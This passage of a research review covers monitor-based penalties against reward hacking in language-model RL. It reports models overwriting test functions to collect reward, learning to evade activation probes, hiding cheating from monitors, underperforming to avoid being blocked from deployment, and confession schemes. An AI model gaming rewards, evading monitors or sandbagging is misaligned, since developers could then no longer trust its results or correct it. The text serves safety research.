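*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares several ways of using a monitor in training. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. A correct program earned 3 points and any program that compiled earned 0.5. The model could also get the full reward by replacing the function that tested its program. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

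They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. Each gave a score for how strongly an answer resembled cheating, and Wong and colleagues used this score in three ways:

- A proportional penalty rose with the monitor's score.
- A threshold penalty was a fixed amount for any score above a cut-off, which they set to flag about 5% of honest answers in a validation test.
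- Screening dropped flagged answers from training, so that they earned neither a reward nor a penalty.

The full penalty was 1.5, 3 or 6 points, compared with a reward of 3 points for a correct program. The penalty depended on the monitor's suspicion, either linearly or with a threshold, and that suspicion may have little to do with how serious the cheating is.

Wong and colleagues compared the setups by measuring the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before cheating had emerged. Reward hacking was less common where this ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.65). The model still learned to cheat under the lightest penalties.

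Stronger penalties also went with more evasion, but this relationship was much weaker. Under the probes, the model's internal representations shifted so that the same text received a lower score than it would have with the original model. The correlation between the strength of the penalty and the size of this shift was 0.24. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that strong penalties suppress cheating than to the claim that they teach evasion.

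Under the heaviest proportional penalty, the model also degenerated in 40% of runs, meaning that its share of correct programs fell to less than half of the original model's, without any reward hacking in the strict sense. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer, honest or not. Suppose the probe gives an honest attempt a score of 0.3 and the attempt has a 20% chance of success. With a maximum penalty of 6, it earns an average of 0.6 for correctness and 0.5 for compiling but loses 1.8, for a total of −0.7. An empty answer with a probe score of zero earns zero. Under a threshold penalty of 6 with 5% false alarms, the same honest attempt would lose only 0.3 on average, for a total of 0.8.

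This is another form of the inaction trap. It was rare outside the heaviest setup. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs degenerated, and two of those had a different cause.

Screening with a probe avoided the shift in representations entirely, but the model still learned to cheat. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. Even when Wong and colleagues replaced the monitor with the true labels, screening failed in 4 of 10 runs. The labels counted an answer as reward hacking only if it replaced the test function without solving the problem. Correct programs that also replaced the function stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the model kept learning to replace it. Screening dropped the cheating answers instead of penalizing them, so nothing counteracted this.

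A further test shows how much the monitors' predictable weaknesses mattered. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, so the model could do nothing to make detection less likely. Cheating then earned an average of 0.8 points (3.5 minus an average penalty of 2.7), compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. In Hochberg's terms, random errors make d₁ and d₂ equal, so the model no longer benefits from concealment.

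A model can learn to evade a probe even if it never cheats. In one run, a probe with a low cut-off at first flagged about 60% of answers. The model did not cheat, so these were all false alarms, and it learned during training to avoid them. The probe caught 89% of known examples of cheating before this training and 48% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that the training had completely succeeded.

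How the penalty enters training may matter as much as its shape. In the experiments above, the penalty entered only through the reward, a number given for each answer. A developer can instead put the monitor's score into the loss, which training reduces directly by adjusting the network. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared the two approaches on a fixed set of 278 cheating and 275 honest answers. Two types of monitor still flagged nearly all the cheating answers after training with a penalty in the reward. When the penalty was in the loss, the monitor used in training flagged none of them afterward, for all four types of monitor and all three seeds. A penalty in the reward therefore seems less likely to make the monitor miss cheating, although Wong and colleagues found that it still can.

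Easier problems reduced cheating even without a penalty. Every unmonitored run ended in reward hacking when the original model could solve about 20% of the training problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve about 49%. This fits Hochberg's prediction that an agent will work honestly when it expects to succeed, but these runs had no penalty, so they provide no evidence about concealment.

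Wong and colleagues then combined easier questions, a lower cut-off and screening with a probe in a medical task, where the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Compared with unmonitored training, agreement with wrong guesses fell by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the partial credit, and accuracy fell by only about one point. The same approach had little effect when the model had to write accurate biographies, where the probe caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged. All these results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers knew about in advance.

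A threshold can also appear in a model's instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model did worse after being told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. However, the paper argues that such studies often lack adequate controls and may only show models following instructions.

### Weak and heavy penalties

The largest set of published training runs shows a different pattern from the one Hochberg's model might suggest, in which penalties mostly replace one kind of cheating with another. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, trained language models to write programs that passed a visible test, and held back further tests. The models lost reward when their answers scored high on a probe for deception. Hochberg reanalysed the released runs of two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters,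 and counted the runs in which the share of programs passing the visible test exceeded the share passing all tests by more than 30 percentage points.

| Weight of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

Large gaps became steadily less common as the penalty rose. This is compatible with the model, in which a heavy enough penalty ends concealed cheating as long as the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work. But it does not support the idea that heavier penalties generally leave more hidden cheating.

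A program can fail the extra tests because of ordinary mistakes, so a large gap does not prove that a model cheated. The gap can also shrink because fewer programs pass the visible test. To check for this, Hochberg compared 176 pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty weight, which was either 1 and 3 or 3 and 10. Under the heavier penalty, the share of programs passing all tests was at least five points higher in 61 pairs and at least five points lower in 18, so the improvement was often real.

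The study also varied how strongly training held each model close to its original version, which also affected the gap. At the strongest setting, every run had a gap below 10 points, with or without a penalty.

Heavier penalties reduced the number of bad outcomes, but a low probe score was still poor evidence of good behaviour. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with an average probe score of 0.1 or less, and 75 of those had a gap of more than 10 points.

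Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a proportional penalty for cheating. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight multiplied by a monitor score between 0 and 1. They tested weights on both sides of the point where cheating stops earning more than an honest failure. If an honest failure has a monitor score of zero, its reward is zero, so cheating earns more whenever its monitor score is below 1 divided by the weight. At a weight of 0.5, cheating always earns more. At a weight of 1 it earns more unless its score is 1, at 2 only if the score is below 0.5, and at 10 only if the score is below 0.1.

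The table shows the share of passing programs that cheated, under two monitors. The HACKTRACE monitor reads the model's internal states as it writes, and the other is a probe that reads its internal states after an added question about honesty. In some runs, Jiang and colleagues added problems with faulty tests that only a cheating program could pass.

| Training problems | Weight | Cheating, HACKTRACE monitor | Cheating, honesty-question probe | Honest passes per attempt, HACKTRACE monitor |
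|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | None | 85.1% | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| Correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% |
| Some faulty tests | None | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Some faulty tests | 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Some faulty tests | 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| Some faulty tests | 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. Under the HACKTRACE monitor, a weight of 0.5 had little or no effect. A weight of 1 left a good deal of cheating, and weights of 2 and 10 nearly eliminated it. Honest passes more than tripled, so the model was not avoiding the penalty by giving up. At a weight of 1, the outcome also depended on the monitor and the length of training. After 260–360 steps, cheating had fallen to zero under the HACKTRACE monitor but was 51% under the other one.

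A weight of 1 corresponds to losing the reward in Hochberg's model, and a weight of 10 corresponds to losing the reward plus a fine of nine times the reward. In the worked example, concealment ends only if the fine is above 3.5, so the weight would have to exceed 4.5.

No penalty weight helps if the monitor stops working. Jiang and colleagues also trained with a simple monitor based on the words in the program, using a penalty weight of 10. At first, the monitor rated a cheating program as more suspicious than an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and 46% of passing programs in training were cheating again. The penalty then fell more heavily on honest programs, so raising it would have made matters worse. A HACKTRACE monitor that was not used in this training flagged 96% of the cheating that the simple monitor missed, much as Hochberg's comparison of two monitors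 would predict.

Heavy proportional penalties worked well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but made many runs degenerate in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is the quality of the monitors, since a more accurate monitor penalizes honest attempts less. Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on examples from unrelated tasks, and in a test on programming problems it caught 51% of cheating and flagged about 10% of honest answers. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on the same kind of task, and it scored cheating higher than honest work on the same problem about 98% of the time.

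Jiang and colleagues' prompts explicitly allowed the model to take shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, the original model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The experiment therefore shows how penalties affect a model that already tends to cheat, and its cheating rates do not predict how often models cheat in ordinary use.

### Rewards for admitting to cheating

Developers can also leave the monitor's findings out of the reward. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its monitors for misaligned behaviour flag an answer in training, because a penalty might teach the model to conceal the behaviour. The monitors remain informative, but training still reinforces any cheating that earned reward.

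OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get more information without adding a penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it did. A separate scorer rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an "anonymous tip line", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A model that turns itself in collects a reward for confessing and keeps the reward it earned by cheating. Kaplow and Shavell's self-reporting scheme, by contrast, still imposes a reduced penalty on offenders who report themselves, which preserves deterrence. Confessions alone do not deter bad behaviour, and OpenAI describes them as a way to expose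 it without preventing it.

In the laboratory cartel experiments, some people joined a cartel just to collect the reward for reporting it. Rewarding models for honest confessions should not create the same incentive to misbehave, because a model that followed its instructions can also earn the reward by accurately saying so.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

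In another experiment, OpenAI graded both the answer and the confession with a weak scorer that the model could fool. The answers increasingly exploited the scorer's flaws, while the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. That may not hold for cheating that is hard to verify, since a scorer that cannot recognize it in the answer may also accept a confession that leaves it out. OpenAI ran these experiments on a small scale and calls them a proof of concept.

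In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded without detection fell from 56% to 6%. The training examples told the agents to misbehave, but the agents also reported misbehaviour that nobody had requested.

The incentive to confess depends on keeping the reward for the task separate from the reward for honesty. Suppose a model earns 1 by cheating and another 0.2 if the scorer accepts its account of what it did as honest. If the developer withdraws the 1 after a confession, a model that confesses gets only 0.2. A model that denies cheating gets 1.2 if the scorer believes it and nothing otherwise. Confessing would then earn more on average only if the scorer caught more than five in six false denials.
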